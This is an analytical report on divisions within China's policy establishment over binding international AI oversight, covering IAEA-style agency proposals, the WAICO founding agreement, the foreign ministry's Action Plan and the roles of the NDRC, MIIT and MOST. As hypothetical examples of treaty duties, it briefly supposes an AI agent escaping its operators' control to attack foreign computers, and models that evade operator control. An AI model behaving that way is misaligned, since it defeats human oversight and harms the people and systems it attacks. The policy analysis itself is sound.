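# Divisions within China's policy establishment over binding international AI oversight

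## Chinese institutions and the meaning of binding oversight

Since 2023, governments, scientists and technology companies have debated whether international law should constrain advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and whether an outside body should check that states comply. China matters to any such arrangement because of the size of its AI industry. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, put China's core AI industries at over 1.2 trillion yuan (about 175 billion US dollars) in 2025, with more than 6,200 companies. Chinese ministries, Communist Party bodies, the armed forces, scholars and companies all have a stake in international AI rules, but they emphasize different things when discussing them.

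The most demanding proposal is for an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Chinese ministries publish regulations and statements but seldom their disagreements, so it requires some inference to judge which Chinese institutions would want to join such an agency if other states offered China a place, on what terms, and whose view would count.

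### What an IAEA-style agency would do

Binding international oversight means AI rules that states are legally required to follow, with an outside body checking compliance. An agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would both set the rules and verify compliance. An early version came from the American company OpenAI, whose *Governance of superintelligence* proposed placing any AI project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Other proposals would have the agency track advanced chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium.

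OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the UN Secretary-General António Guterres have both proposed an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, but Afina and Lewis (2023) argued in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* that the two technologies are too different for this to work. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, also raised the political difficulty that experts still disagree about whether, when and how AI might cause a catastrophe, whereas the use of atomic weapons in the Second World War had made the nuclear danger plain before states founded the IAEA in 1957.

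Wasil also notes that the IAEA sets safety standards, conducts inspections and runs an emergency centre that shares information in a nuclear crisis, but cannot punish anyone. When its inspectors found Iran in breach of its obligations, the agency reported the case to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. The chemical weapons inspectorate works in a similar way, but stricter enforcement against Syria, which had Russia's support, failed in the Council. China, like Russia, has a veto there, so if an AI agency relied on the Council for enforcement, Beijing could block penalties against itself. It could not so easily undo what inspectors had already seen, so granting access to laboratories and data centres would be the most demanding part of membership.

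### Party, state and army

China's ruling party and government have parallel structures, and the party has authority over the government. In the government, the State Council (roughly a cabinet) oversees the ministries and issues the major national plans for AI. The National People's Congress, the legislature, would have to pass any comprehensive AI law. In the party, commissions led by top leaders each direct the ministries in one policy area, such as cyberspace, science or foreign affairs. Some institutions belong to both. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, also serves as the office of the party's cyberspace commission, and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) serves as the office of the science commission.

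Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* is the most detailed public description of these bodies. According to Sheehan, the ministries, the CAC and the economic planners have issued almost all of China's AI regulations. The bodies above them are important for setting direction and giving approval but usually don't work on the details.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is outside this arrangement and answers to the party's Central Military Commission, not the State Council. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a second map from 2026, describes a separate military channel in which local teams from the commission's own science and technology arm watch for commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users. No civilian ministry can give the PLA orders, so a promise that diplomats make about AI has to reach it through the party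 leadership.

| Institution | Formal job in AI policy |
|---|---|
| State Council | Issues national AI development plans; oversees the ministries |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy and computing infrastructure; leads the "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy. Analysts also report a role coordinating AI policy across ministries, which no public document sets out |
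| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial uses of AI and many technical standards |
| MOST | Research funding, scientific strategy and advice to the leadership |
| CAC | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules; requires registration and testing of models |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | AI diplomacy, which its arms control department coordinates |
| Ministry of Public Security | Policing of cybercrime and network security |
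| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Civilian intelligence; takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities |
| PLA | Military uses and military risks of AI |

No institution in the table combines deep technical knowledge of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) with authority over the others. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds the same gap in Washington. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese experts presented in 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, does not close it. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions and does not test models itself, although several of its members do.

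Sheehan sees a similar mismatch among people. Those best placed to talk to Americans often have little power in the system, while powerful people often lack the experience or inclination to talk to foreigners. The officials an international agency deals with may therefore not be the ones whose consent matters. The foreign ministry can state China's position, but Asia Society points out that it lacks the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct the planners, the internet regulator or the army.

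### Four degrees of obligation

Joining an international arrangement can require very little of a state or a great deal, so it helps to distinguish four degrees of obligation.

A political commitment is a public promise between states that is not legally binding. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society described this as the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. Neither government can inspect the other's compliance, and either could change its position without breaking a treaty.

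A notification duty obliges a state to tell other states or an agency about an AI incident, a test result or a training run. Under such a duty, Beijing would have to report it if an AI agent in a Chinese laboratory escaped its operators' control and attacked computers abroad. The nearest real case is the channel that Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to set up in September 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would pass on. The governments therefore have a way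 to notify each other but no defined duty to do so.

A binding standard is a shared technical or safety requirement that states must enforce at home. A treaty might ban the release of any frontier model that has not passed an agreed test of whether it can help people make biological weapons, and leave each government to enforce the ban on its own companies. China already has a domestic system for enforcing something like this, since the CAC requires companies to register models and test them before deployment. Under a treaty, however, Beijing could no longer set or change the requirement alone.

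A verified limit restricts the development or use of AI and lets outsiders check compliance. For example, a treaty could cap the computing power used in any one training run and allow foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres to check the records. This is the only one of the four degrees that always includes both a legal duty and an outside check. A notification duty or a binding standard counts as binding oversight only if the treaty also lets an outside body check compliance, and a political commitment never counts as binding oversight.

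The degrees of binding oversight also differ in how many institutions have to act. Leaders and diplomats can make a political commitment largely by themselves. A notification duty would require the CAC, the police and perhaps the MSS to quickly share what they know about an incident with foreigners. Data-centre inspections would cover infrastructure that the NDRC plans and that the PLA may have reasons to keep closed. These are inferences from the institutions' formal roles, not positions they have published.

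### What support for "global governance" leaves open

China's top leaders often endorse global AI governance. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Xi called its creation a milestone in the history of AI. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO is to promote international cooperation and global governance and to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

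A state can share these aims without accepting any particular duty. Xinhua's account of the agreement mentions no inspections, no common safety tests and no duty to report incidents. A country can be a full legal member of an organisation and still have no obligations to it regarding its AI models. In late September 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Beijing wanted the United Nations to have a central role in a fairer system of AI governance, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. His statement shows where Beijing wants states to negotiate, but not which of the four degrees it would accept.

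The phrase "binding oversight" can cover very different bodies, and one person can support more than one of them. Guterres has proposed an agency like the IAEA, and he also went to Shanghai to welcome WAICO, which Xinhua quoted him as calling a "natural development" of Xi's earlier governance initiative. The missing inspection clause does not amount to a refusal. It leaves the question open, and answering it requires other evidence.

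Sheehan thinks that, for now, the most important AI safety measures will be those that the United States and China each take at home, perhaps with some light coordination. He considers it unlikely that either will act because the other has promised to do the same. Treaties depend on that kind of exchange, so if he is right, the obstacle to the stronger degrees of binding oversight goes beyond any one Chinese ministry.

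### Weighing evidence from a closed system

Laws, regulations and official statements are the firmest evidence because institutions issue them in their own names. The order of signatures can also be informative. Sheehan observes that the NDRC has been the second signatory on key AI regulations since mid-2023. But published texts leave things out. The leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT's debut and never announced it, so someone who read only official documents would miss one of the main changes in the system.

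An official statement is also good evidence only of the issuing government's position. After the September summit, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Days later, Guo was still speaking of an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". The two sides' accounts differed more in November, when Bessent told an American broadcaster that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* carried his account, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese readout, Xi said in general terms that AI should always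 remain under human control. That general position is well documented, but the evidence for the specific military promise, which the PLA would have to carry out, is one American official's account.

State-media commentary ranks lower, and it often appears on the same page as official text. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relayed Xi's words from Xinhua and then added remarks from scholars in Shanghai and Beijing. Xi's relayed words are an official record, while the scholars' remarks show what the editors of a party newspaper were willing to print. Those remarks give some idea of the acceptable range of opinion but do not commit any ministry.

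Writing from affiliated think tanks is harder to interpret. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found that provisions in China's early AI rules often originated in work by think tanks and academics, including a research academy under MIIT. A think-tank paper can therefore be an early sign of policy, or it can propose an idea that officials will drop. Access to officials is, by itself, weak evidence of influence. Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University, said in Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) that such semi-official talks between officials and private experts let participants convey proposals to decision-making departments, but he did not say how often the departments adopt them. Since few Chinese scholars will argue against a line that Xi has set, a paper that repeats the line reveals less about its author's views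 than one that stretches it.

Analysts' interviews are almost the only source on disputes between ministries, and readers can rarely check them. Sheehan reports that parts of the bureaucracy competed in 2024 to own the body that became CnAISDA, and that he and others "were told" it now sits under the NDRC. He has also heard, but says he cannot confirm, that an NDRC vice-chair leads a government-wide working group on AI policy. He warns that outsiders find the internal politics and turf wars very hard to understand, and that readers should treat parts of his account as "(informed) speculation". The warning applies far more to his remarks on rivalry and influence than to his description of formal responsibilities, much of which published regulations and plans confirm.

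The weakest evidence is who attends a meeting. In September 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs trade negotiations with Washington, had led a first conversation on AI with Bessent inside the trade talks, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, published by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Sheehan had already named He as the logical counterpart, because Washington appeared to have put its Treasury Secretary in charge and He usually dealt with him. That is a simpler explanation than economic officials having taken the subject away from the diplomats, even though the foreign ministry had led the previous round, in 2024. Summit delegations are just as ambiguous. China sent a vice-minister of science to the British AI summit of 2023 and a vice premier to the Paris summit of 2025, which may reflect growing commitment or the way China was invited. According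 to Sheehan, Chinese leaders believed the British invitation had come at the last minute, while the French one came early and was addressed to the top leadership.

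## The foreign ministry: universal rules through the UN

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs speaks for China when governments discuss AI rules. It wants states to make rules that apply to every country, with the United Nations at the centre of the process. It also wants the rules to respect national sovereignty and leave every country free to develop the technology. The ministry has set out these views in a series of published texts. It is less clear how much obligation it would accept, because the texts name many subjects for cooperation and hardly any duties.

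### The case for universal rules

AI will affect every country, but most countries have no frontier developers and little voice where governments discuss the risks. In the ministry's view, rules that a few advanced states wrote for everyone else would lack authority. A November 2026 commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, *人工智能全球治理重在行动*, made the same complaint, describing AI governance as slow and badly fragmented, with developing countries seriously under-represented. Guterres gave the argument some support in Shanghai in July, when he warned against leaving AI to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua.

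Universal rules also have a safety rationale, although Chinese officials put more weight on fairness. A treaty limited to the United States, Europe and their allies would leave developers free to work elsewhere, and people in the treaty countries could still download a dangerous model released outside them. Poorer states may also lack the laboratories and trained regulators to test a model or enforce a rule. The ministry repeatedly asks for "capacity building", meaning training, shared infrastructure and technical help. Officials usually present this as a way to spread the benefits of AI, but poorer states would also need it to apply universal rules.

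The ministry also worries that governments will use security as a pretext. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that Xi, in his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, opposed stretching the concept of national security in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. InfoCom puts the remarks in the context of American export controls, which have limited China's access to advanced chips since 2022. If an IAEA-style agency tracked chips, Beijing would probably see that as an extension of those controls unless the agreement also secured China's chip supply.

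Negotiations among nearly 200 governments, however, are slow and tend to settle on what the least willing participant will accept, while only a few countries host the training runs that worry safety researchers most. The ministry does not reject talks among fewer countries. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the new dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", Yeni Şafak reported, and said it rested on respect, fairness and reciprocity. But he presented it as a contribution to global governance, not a substitute for it.

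### Why arms control diplomats handle AI

The Department of Arms Control coordinates the ministry's work on AI, and the department's head also holds the title of AI coordinator. The ministry's website lists *Artificial Intelligence Issues* among the department's subjects, along with nuclear issues, chemical and biological weapons, outer space and information security. The ministry doesn't explain the arrangement there, but the most likely reason is that some of the first diplomatic negotiations on AI were the UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which arms control diplomats handled.

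The department's work has since spread well beyond weapons. Its web page lists seven AI documents from November 2022 to September 2025, and only one, an April 2025 submission to the UN, has the military domain in its title. The oldest is a position paper on ethics, and others deal with capacity building and international cooperation on "AI+". Judging by this list, the coordinator's job covers civilian governance and development diplomacy as well as arms. The coordinator's title appears to carry no authority outside the ministry.

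This arrangement could matter if states ever negotiated an inspection agency. The officials drafting China's AI positions work alongside colleagues who handle nuclear and chemical weapons, so they are well placed to understand how inspections work and how governments have limited them. That knowledge would be equally useful whether a government wanted verification or wanted to avoid it.

### What the ministry's documents ask of states

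Xi put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and it opposes exclusive groups that keep others from doing so. It also supports discussions within the UN framework on setting up an international institution to govern AI, which is the closest the ministry comes to backing an international agency. This is a very weak commitment, because a government could fulfil it by attending meetings, and the Initiative gives the institution no powers of inspection. But because the Initiative bears Xi's name, an official in Beijing who wanted to explore the idea of an agency could cite it without departing from the leadership's line.

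The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* is the fullest statement of the position. The World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, and its governance meeting issued the plan in their own names on 26 July 2025. It has 13 points and no signatories, deadlines or penalties.

Treaties usually mark legal duties with "shall", which does not appear in the official English text of the plan. Most points begin "we need to", and the rest mainly use "encourage", "support", "advocate" or "call for". Some use firmer verbs. Under the ninth point, governments should regularly assess the safety of AI in public services and "strictly enforce" data and privacy protection. Under the eleventh, they should fulfil their commitments in the Global Digital Compact, but the Compact is itself a political document that UN members adopted in 2024. Under the tenth, on safety, states need to "build" a system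 for testing AI risks, but only to "explore" ways of sorting AI systems into risk tiers and of tracing AI services to prevent misuse.

The table compares the main commitments with the four degrees of obligation. The last column is an inference about what a treaty would have to add.

| Subject | Wording in the Action Plan | Degree as written | What would make it stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI threats and emergencies | "promote the sharing of information" and develop emergency responses | Political commitment | A list of reportable incidents, a recipient and a deadline would create a notification duty |
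| Testing | "build a risk testing and evaluation system" | Political commitment | Common tests that every state had to enforce would be a binding standard |
| Tracing AI services | "explore traceability management systems" | Political commitment | A required method of tracing would be a binding standard |
| Technical standards | "support more dialogue among standard-setting bodies" | Political commitment | A duty to apply the resulting standards at home |
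| Accepting foreign test results | "encourage" leading countries to build "mutual recognition platforms" | Political commitment | A duty to accept results from approved laboratories |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | "support the establishment and early operation" of both | Political commitment | Powers that the UN has not given either body |
| Limits on training or deployment | None | None | A cap or ban, with outside access to check it |

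Every commitment in the plan is therefore political. Several cover the same subjects that stronger commitments would. For example, someone drafting a duty to report AI incidents could build on the plan's language about sharing information and plausibly claim to be carrying out Chinese policy. The plan has no similar language to support a verified limit. It contains no cap on computing power, no threshold above which developers would need permission and no role for foreign inspectors. Its call for a "unified computing power standard system" is part of a point about building more infrastructure.

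Mutual recognition is the plan's most interesting item for anyone hoping to move China toward common rules. A Chinese laboratory would test a Chinese model, and foreign regulators would accept the result. Those regulators would want agreed methods and some assurance that the laboratory was competent, which might in time lead to shared standards and even outside audits of the laboratories. But Chinese laboratories would still do the testing, so the scheme would suit a government that wants its products accepted abroad and does not want foreigners examining its models. The plan lists mutual recognition under capacity building for developing countries, so it may have been intended more as a service to importers than as a safety measure.

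On standards, the plan points to the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose technical standards states and companies generally adopt by choice. It also stresses industry's role in drafting them. A standard from these bodies would bind Chinese developers only if the Chinese government made it compulsory.

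The plan's guiding principles include respect for national sovereignty, which its point on the UN repeats. A state can still legally accept inspections, because signing an inspection treaty is an exercise of its sovereignty, but the principle implies that a majority of other states could not impose them on China. The plan also calls for respect for "developmental differences". In climate negotiations, China has long argued that countries at different stages of development should have different duties. That argument would be awkward to apply to AI, because few countries have more capable developers than China, and a treaty that exempted China would miss one of the main sources of risk.

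### The case against slowing down

Proposals to slow or pause frontier development conflict with the aims of the plan. It encourages "bold experimentation" and calls for data centres, networks and computing power to be built faster. It also urges governments to remove technology barriers and spread AI through manufacturing, health care, education and farming. Its safety provisions are for managing risks while development continues.

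The ministry's public remarks in the autumn of 2026 followed the same line. In late September, Guo spoke of dialogue with Washington as a path toward AI "for good and for all". In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke of guarding against risks alongside cooperation. Neither man endorsed a slower pace or directly addressed the idea, but it is fairly safe to infer that the ministry would oppose a general slowdown, given how much weight it places on every country's right to develop AI.

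From Beijing's point of view, a freeze might lock in American companies' lead while export controls remained in force. Countries with little AI of their own might also fear that a pause would delay benefits that richer countries already enjoy. Supporters could answer that a pause need only apply to the few largest training runs, which a clinic in Laos or Zambia does not depend on. If frontier work stopped everywhere, followers would also have time to catch up. This answer is persuasive only if the leaders actually stop, and nobody can be sure of that without the intrusive checks that the ministry's documents leave out.

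The plan's language is compatible with narrower restrictions. It calls for AI that is safe and controllable and for "targeted prevention and response measures" against the risks that assessments identify. If testers found that a particular kind of model evaded its operators' control, Chinese diplomats could cite the plan in support of restricting that kind of model.

### How WAICO came about

China proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, the day it published the Action Plan, according to CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel. The plan does not mention the organisation. For almost a year, no other country formally announced that it would join, according to a Reuters report cited in Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). In June 2026, the government said it was stepping up preparations, at a press conference on a white paper about China's proposals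 for global governance in general, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China on 16 July 2026. The foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists the other signatories as including deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, a senior Kremlin official, and Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs. It also identifies Wang as a member of the party's Political Bureau, so although the ministry may lack the rank to direct other ministries, its minister belongs to the party's top leadership.

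The 29 first signatories included 12 Asian and 10 African countries, according to the count Stan relays. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, from a popular technology site, has a full list that matches those totals. The other seven were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela. The list includes no European Union members, nor the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea or India. WAICO's membership does extend beyond China's closest partners to large developing countries with substantial ties to Western governments, such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. But an agency with these members that was meant to control the training of frontier models would have legal authority over China's developers and not over those in the United States.

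Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed the next day, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). These countries brought the total to 37, and by November the ministry counted 38 founding members.

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The committee's decision is one sentence long and gives no reasons or conditions. Three days later, in remarks carried by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Guo said China had taken the lead in ratifying and offered this as proof of its "sincere willingness and firm commitment". He also spoke of preparations still under way and of getting the organisation running. WAICO therefore had a large group of signatories by mid-November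 but was not yet fully operational.

### What WAICO could require of its members

China's official accounts describe the agreement without reproducing it. The ministry summarises WAICO's legal status, principles, aims and location, and describes it as independent and as following the purposes of the UN Charter. The summary does not cover the organisation's governing bodies, voting rules or budget. It also does not state how many ratifications will bring the agreement into force, how a member can leave, or whether WAICO may demand reports, set standards or inspect anything. The legislature's decision does not provide these details either.

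These details will determine what membership means. If every state has one vote and a majority can adopt binding decisions, developing countries could in principle impose duties on China. If members decide by consensus, any member, including China, can block a duty it dislikes. An organisation that relies on voluntary payments from its host is also less likely to investigate the host's companies. Rules that let members leave easily would weaken any duty in the agreement.

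The RCC, a regional body for communications authorities in former Soviet states, is more specific than the ministry. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the new organisation's three main functions as harmonising technical standards, ensuring that AI systems work together and supporting open-source development. Six RCC members were among the first signatories, so the RCC had reason to be well informed, but it gives no source for the list. The functions fit the Action Plan, which favours compatible standards and open-source communities. Even if the list is accurate, "harmonising" could mean anything from publishing advice to adopting rules that members have to enforce, and only such rules would be binding.

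Chinese officials describe WAICO's purpose mainly in terms of development. 吳 reports in *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理* that, on the evening of the signing, Wang told Pakistan's foreign minister the organisation would build consensus, promote practical cooperation and strengthen capacity so that countries of the Global South could benefit equally. In November Guo said its focus was practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. At the July conference Xi had announced 5,000 places in AI training and seminars for developing countries, and InfoCom reported that he also wanted to work with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. In these remarks, neither Wang nor Guo said WAICO would check on developers.

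On this evidence, WAICO resembles an organisation for development aid and technical standards more than an IAEA-style agency. The founding agreement is a legal instrument, but the aims China has published from it amount only to political commitments. A reporting or testing clause in the full text would change that assessment, as would a later protocol adding such duties, if the agreement allows one.

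### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The ministry describes the UN as the "main channel" for AI governance, yet it has founded an independent organisation, WAICO, in Shanghai. Officials see no conflict, since WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter and Guterres attended the signing. WAICO could complement the UN's work by training regulators in poorer countries and helping them take part in UN negotiations. But if it wrote its own technical standards, governments might choose between rival sets of rules, worsening the fragmentation that Chinese officials complain about.

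The UN has two new bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments and others a place to talk. The General Assembly set their terms of reference on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. China had backed both bodies a month earlier in the Action Plan. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel promised a balanced assessment of AI's opportunities and risks.

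China gives up little by supporting these bodies, because neither can inspect a laboratory. Still, with Chinese backing, the panel could narrow the expert disagreement about catastrophic risk that Wasil described in a way that a purely Western report could not. Stated support alone does not show that China will help. Better evidence would be Chinese delegates letting the panel discuss severe risks frankly and Chinese companies giving it access to their test results.

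### Wang Yi's call for globally applicable rules

On 23 October 2026 Wang went a little further than usual. He said China and the United States had both the ability and the responsibility to develop and govern AI well, and called on them to "jointly discuss globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He added that AI should remain under human control and serve common prosperity and common security.

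"Rules and standards" are a more ambitious goal than a hotline for incidents. Standards that applied everywhere could become binding if states later agreed to enforce them. But Wang offered only a political commitment to discuss them, and he did not mention a treaty, a test or an outside check.

He also left open who would write the rules. The two governments might draft them and invite others to adopt them, which would be faster but hard to reconcile with the claim that every country deserves a say. Or they might settle their differences privately and then take a common position to the UN. The second approach would fit the ministry's earlier documents better. It would also ease a practical problem with universal negotiations, which is that hardly any rule on frontier AI can work without the consent of both Washington and Beijing.

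### Influence without constraint

A sceptic can make a strong case that this diplomacy is meant to gain China influence without limiting its freedom of action. Beijing proposed WAICO, hosts it and signed up members who mostly want technology and training that Chinese companies can supply. Work on common standards could open markets for those companies. The published commitments require nothing of Chinese frontier developers, and the emphasis on sovereignty gives Beijing grounds to object to inspectors.

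The ministry answers that poorer countries need skills and a say in decisions before anyone can speak of global rules, and that China is providing both. Guo has invited more members to join WAICO. He also points to how quickly China ratified the agreement, which Economic Daily noted took less than four months.

The reply is convincing about participation. Many governments outside the wealthy democracies evidently want a forum on AI, and training their officials is useful whatever China's motives are. A state can also seek influence while accepting limits, as the founders of most international organisations have done. Rapid ratification is weaker evidence, because although it commits China to the organisation, any government would have good reason to ratify quickly an agreement that gave it a headquarters and required little in return. A better test would be whether WAICO ever requires Chinese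 developers to report or prove something that the CAC does not already require.

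## The planning, industry and science ministries: development first

If WAICO or any other body placed new duties on Chinese developers, much of the burden would fall on work that the economic planners (the NDRC), the industry ministry (MIIT) and the science ministry (MOST) are trying to expand. The label "development first" fits their plans fairly well, but their jobs differ, and in 2026 all three signed rules that let a review committee halt an AI project.

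### Why a limit set now could cost China more

The Chinese government expects AI to make the economy more productive. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" plan for spreading the technology, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025). The plan aims to use AI to speed up scientific discovery, modernise farms and factories, and do jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. It also aims to make the "intelligent economy" a major source of growth by 2030. Experts quoted in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) also expected the plan to foster new industries. If they are right, each year's delay would mean lost output, although the plan sets targets only for adoption and does not estimate how much output it would add.

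China is also short of advanced chips. Its current five-year plan is the first since the United States and its partners imposed export controls on them, according to the *Forum* (2026) of DigiChina, a Stanford University project. An international limit would therefore add to one that other governments had already imposed.

How much a treaty would add to that disadvantage depends on its design. Suppose American developers had ten units of computing power and Chinese developers had two. Freezing each country's total would make the five-to-one gap permanent. If the treaty instead capped any single training run at two units, it would restrict only the Americans, at least at first. They would keep the models they had already trained and still have more chips for experiments and for serving customers, but the gap at the frontier might narrow. The development-first argument is therefore much stronger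 against a freeze on national totals than against a cap on the largest runs.

Beijing's interest in binding limits also depends on whether it expects to catch up. Researchers quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) noticed confidence in the new five-year plan. One of them, Meicen Sun, recalled that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers had mainly wanted not to fall too far behind the United States. A government that expects to draw level has more to lose from a freeze than one that expects to stay behind, which might welcome a limit on the leader.

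### The NDRC: one published role and one reported role

Before 2023, the NDRC's main contribution to AI was a programme to build data centres in western China, where land and electricity are cheaper, to serve users in the east. That programme has grown into a national computing network. The commission also has considerable power over funding, and Sheehan describes it as a "super ministry" that attracts talented officials.

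The NDRC's role grew after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Chinese leaders had spent the previous two years tightening control over technology companies, but according to Sheehan, an alarming gap with the United States made them reconsider the balance between control and growth. As part of that change, they reportedly gave the NDRC a coordinating role. Sheehan doesn't know how the coordination works or how effective it is, and the order of signatures on regulations cannot show who settled a disagreement.

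The AI+ plan gives the NDRC a narrower written role, instructing it in the closing section to "strengthen overall coordination" of the plan. The plan covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation, the last of which includes work on international AI rules. The NDRC therefore has a published mandate that overlaps with the foreign ministry's work, though the plan does not put it in charge of negotiations.

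In 2023 Beijing created a National Data Administration under the NDRC to make data more useful to the economy. According to Sheehan, this took some power from the CAC, which had focused on regulating data. The new body's first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan thinks may have been a political compromise. If CnAISDA sits under the NDRC, as he was told, the commission is also responsible for some safety work.

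NDRC officials present AI policy largely as encouragement to business. When the AI+ plan came out, one official said it would give the market direction and confidence, according to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2025). The same official acknowledged security risks and threats to jobs, and described governance as a way to deal with them while adoption continued. The commission has also issued a plan with the National Energy Administration that aims for globally leading research platforms for AI in energy, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025).

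### MIIT: factories, tests and standards

MIIT is closer to the companies that use AI. It co-signs the CAC's AI regulations, and Sheehan credits it with much of the technical work behind them. Institutes under the ministry, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, write standards, test systems and certify them.

The government's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* sets ambitious targets for a sector MIIT oversees. According to CSET, the plan calls for the deep use of three to five general-purpose large models in manufacturing, along with specialised models for every industrial sector. It sets a target of 1,000 benchmark enterprises and two or three globally influential companies with other firms built around them. It also promises to strengthen safety governance across the board.

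MIIT has industrial policy reasons to want some rules. Factory owners will hesitate to let an AI system run machinery without evidence that it is reliable, and common standards make equipment easier to sell across provinces or abroad. An international standard would also create work for MIIT's institutes, especially if other countries accepted their test results. These are inferences from the ministry's responsibilities, but they suggest that MIIT would object less to a shared test than to a limit on what companies may build.

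### MOST: from running the AI plan to advising the party

For several years MOST was the leading ministry on AI. On 20 July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) calls seminal. Sheehan believes MOST was probably the plan's lead author and is certain it led the implementation. Expert committees under the ministry then published AI ethics principles, and he traces some of the language in China's Global AI Governance Initiative to those principles.

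In 2023 the party revived its Central Science and Technology Commission and made MOST the commission's office. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest decision-making group, became chair of the commission, and the science minister, Yin Hejun, became director of its office. MOST gave up peripheral work such as agricultural science but kept strategic planning, including how to overcome China's dependence on foreign technology. People in China have told Sheehan that the ministry is now supposed to resemble the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the American president, although MOST is more directly involved in allocating research money.

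The ministry has therefore lost some of its role in writing AI rules but gained a more direct route to the leadership. That could matter a great deal for frontier risk, because MOST would be a natural body to tell the party's leaders if Chinese scientists concluded that loss of control was close. The same office advises them on how to catch up in science, and its published role does not show which concern would come first.

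### The adoption targets and the five-year plan

The AI+ plan sets a target of more than 70 per cent "penetration" of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Its goal for 2035 is for China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" and smart society. The plan does not define penetration, so it is unclear whether the figures refer to people, companies or products. Its examples of smart devices include connected cars, AI phones, home appliances, wearables and robots. Many of these can run on modest models, so China could probably make substantial progress toward the targets without training the world's most powerful systems.

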